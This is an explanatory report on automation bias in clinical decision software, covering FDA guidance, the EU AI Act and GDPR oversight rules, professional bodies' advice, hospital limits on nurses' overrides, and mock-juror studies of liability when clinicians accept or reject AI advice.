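The 2022 version of FDA's guidance called for software to offer more than one recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that software with a single recommendation can now count as exempt. The new guidance is narrower than that, because such software still fails the third condition. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, however, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new version also allows some risk scores.

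This change could affect automation bias, because a doctor given three possible diagnoses must at least choose between them, whereas she can accept a single diagnosis without considering another. None of the experiments described earlier compared the two formats.

FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a professional with little time is unlikely to review the basis of the advice. The enforcement policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Cooley gives 24 hours as an example of an immediate response, but the guidance sets no general time limit. Telephone software that advises whether a baby needs an ambulance would probably count as urgent. FDA's examples of exempt software include a list of approved treatments for a patient's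 asthma.

The guidance says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that FDA's only source for this is a 2004 aerospace paper and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. Later experiments leave little doubt that automation bias occurs in medicine, but none of those described earlier randomly gave some clinicians less time than others. FDA's claim about urgency is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In any case, treating a program for urgent decisions as a device puts it under FDA's oversight but does not give the nurse on the telephone any more time.

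### When the user is a school aide

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals, whom the FDA defines as people licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. A registered school nurse qualifies, but a secretary who covers the health room does not. An unlicensed aide probably doesn't either, unless she has another recognised credential, such as state certification as a nursing assistant.

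Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. FDA's guidance does not mention school aides, but a triage program designed for unlicensed aides would seem to be a device too, however well it explained its advice. The developer could still sell it by meeting the device rules or under one of FDA's separate policies for low-risk software.

A school could create the same risk with exempt software. Suppose a company designs a program for nurses, and a school gives the login to its secretary. The program probably keeps its exemption, because the conditions concern its intended user. But the exemption is based on the user being able to judge the advice, and the secretary may not be able to do that.

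State law and the school's rules determine what a school aide may do with the software's advice. Under 2019 national guidelines from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, nurses cannot delegate nursing judgement. An aide might therefore read out a protocol's questions and record the answers, while the nurse decides whether a wheezing boy can return to class. A school could let the aide call an ambulance on her own authority but require her to ring the nurse before acting on reassuring advice.

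### Article 14 of the European AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable this person to remain aware that people tend to rely on such output automatically or too much, especially when it recommends a decision. The article calls this tendency automation bias.

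Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the video about AI's pitfalls had little effect on radiologists. Article 26 may help more, because it requires organisations such as hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If nurses needed a doctor's permission for every refusal, their hospital might struggle to show that they had that authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for checking.

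These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives two new dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, which includes uses in education and access to essential services.
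- 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices.

The second date therefore applies to medical devices, which include much of the software that advises on a child's diagnosis or treatment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers' agreement in May 2026 settled whether the high-risk rules covered such devices. Those rules apply where an independent body must assess the device before sale.

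The education category covers purposes such as admissions and marking, so a dose calculator does not fall under it merely because a school uses it. The high-risk list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage program that is also a medical device could arguably be subject to both dates.

Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by computer if the effects on them are significant. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, quote official guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". If a triage nurse had to accept whatever urgency level the program chose, her involvement would arguably not meet this standard.

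### What professional bodies advise

The American Nurses Association says that technology supplements nurses' knowledge and skill without replacing them, and that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails. Holding nurses to this duty is fair only if their employers let them act on their judgement.

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, puts more of the responsibility on hospitals. It says staff need enough time to oversee AI without distraction or burnout. It also recommends labels and safety ratings specific to children, training in common AI errors, and regular audits in which the auditor does not know whether a person or a program wrote the report. If nobody can independently verify a result, such as a risk score based on features that people cannot see in the image, the software should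 clearly display its limits.

The societies warn that automation bias may be worse in understaffed hospitals, where the human check is already weak. They consider AI unready for child abuse investigations, and want hospitals to have clear rules for staff who consult general-purpose language models on their own initiative. They do not say how long a check should take, and they cannot require hospitals to give staff the time for it.

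| Text | Whom it addresses | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four conditions in the 2016 American law | Software developers | Binding |
| FDA guidance on those conditions | Software developers | Advice; developers may meet the law in other ways |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI | Law, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals and other organisations using high-risk AI | As for Article 14 |
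| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Binding |
| Radiology societies' joint statement | Hospitals, radiologists and developers | Advice |

None of the binding texts in the table directly gives a nurse the right to refuse a program's advice against her manager's instructions.

### Asking permission to override

Some nurses cannot override a software alert without a doctor's permission. Lisa Bannon's 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* describes a cancer nurse in California whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. The nurse believed the patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count, but hospital rules required her to take blood unless a doctor agreed to override the alert. She said she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong, and she took the blood.

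Bannon also reports a survey of about 1,000 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these, about one in six could override it themselves, about a third needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and nearly a third could not override it at all. The survey cannot show how common rules limiting overrides are, because the union is critical of such software, nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and some of the algorithms concerned staffing.

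The Associated Press described a more dangerous case in 2025. A computer system in a Nevada hospital flagged a patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis and could be harmed by that much fluid. His supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient received a slower infusion only after a doctor intervened.

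Hospitals have good reason to limit overrides, because sepsis can kill quickly and a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert may delay treatment. But they have a much stronger case for requiring a blood test than for requiring a large infusion. A hospital could let any nurse pause a drug or infusion while she calls a doctor, but require a second opinion before she cancels a test or a call for help.

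Managers can also discourage refusal by judging staff on how often they comply. Penda Health's ranking of its Kenyan officers, for example, gave them no credit for rejecting bad advice. Suppose a nurse receives 200 recommendations, four of them wrong, and refuses only those four. Her compliance rate is 98%, so she ranks below a colleague who scores 100% by accepting every recommendation without checking it.

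### How mock jurors assign blame

A clinician with full authority to refuse advice may still fear a lawsuit if she refuses it and is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, one of them bleeding in the brain, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

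| What the jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 260 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% almost certainly was not. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

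For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, researchers recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI system recommended for a woman with ovarian cancer. The recommended dose was either standard or unusual. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow AI advice to depart from standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

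These results could give clinicians a reason to defer to the software. If a radiologist rejects a correct flag, a jury may treat her more harshly than if the hospital had no AI. If she accepts a false one, the patient will often have an unnecessary test, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed finding. A radiologist who mainly wanted to avoid blame would therefore accept doubtful flags, and a child might have a needless scan under sedation.

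How the radiologist uses the software also affects jurors' opinions. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that an AI system had flagged. A doctor then gave the patient a drug that made the bleeding more dangerous, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so. (Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading. These figures give 41%.)

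Reading images first without software may protect the radiologist in court more than it protects patients, because it hardly helped the radiologists in Milan resist wrong advice. The two findings are compatible because the jurors were judging the opposite mistake, a refusal of correct advice. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

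Unlike participants in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. The experiments also concerned doctors and mostly adult patients, so they are weak evidence about how a jury would treat a school nurse who refused a program's advice about a child.

### Whether the human check only moves the blame

Critics argue that a human check often does little for patients and mainly provides somebody to blame. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital tells her to use an AI system for chest pain. She believes it is more accurate than the average heart specialist. For one patient, it gives a 76% chance of condition A, 13% of B, and 11% of eight other conditions combined. She treats him for A, but he has one of the eight, and the treatment is dangerous for him.

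Under ordinary negligence law, the doctor is at fault if a specialist would have made the right decision. Yet the hospital made her error more likely by giving her little time and telling her to trust the system. Even if the system's percentages are accurate, a doctor who always treats the most likely condition in such cases will be wrong 24 times in 100. The hospital can foresee this when it buys the system, but the doctor may be unable to tell which 24 patients are the exceptions.

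Holm and colleagues accept that a professional who follows obviously flawed advice can be negligent. For other cases, they favour no-fault compensation, as in New Zealand, where injured patients can receive payment without proving that anyone made a mistake. Staff then have less reason to hide errors. The main drawbacks are the cost and the possible loss of a deterrent to careless practice. Such a scheme would be fairer to the junior doctor, but it would not make her better at catching the system's errors.

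The objection is right about some checks. If UCSF's pharmacists had spent just 30 seconds on each of their 5,000 daily alerts, the work would have taken about 42 hours a day. Careful review is impossible under those conditions, so a hospital cannot rely on it as a safeguard.

Defenders of human checks can reply that they work when the person has enough time, information and authority. A hospital can test for all three:

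- **Time:** If a proper check takes two minutes and a nurse receives 30 recommendations a shift, the rota needs an hour for checking.
- **Information:** She needs something independent of the program, such as a fresh weight, the parent's account or the child in front of her.
- **Authority:** She can pause a risky action without permission, and nobody counts a justified refusal against her.

The Seoul emergency doctors nearly met these conditions and rejected almost all irrelevant alerts, though it may have helped that they had already decided what to prescribe.

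Other experiments show that the three conditions are not enough. The physicians in Pakistan and Lyell and colleagues' students could consult references and reject the advice, yet both groups did worse when it was wrong. People also need the skill to recognise wrong advice and a habit of looking for it. A hospital would therefore have to test how often its staff catch planted errors before relying on them as a safeguard.

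The conditions can also help decide who should answer for a mistake. If a nurse had the time and a scale to weigh a toddler, and the authority to stop the dose, she shares responsibility for accepting an absurd weight. If the hospital gave her 40 children to care for and disciplined staff for overriding the program, the hospital bears most of the responsibility. By the same test, a school should not count a secretary following a flow chart as its human check.
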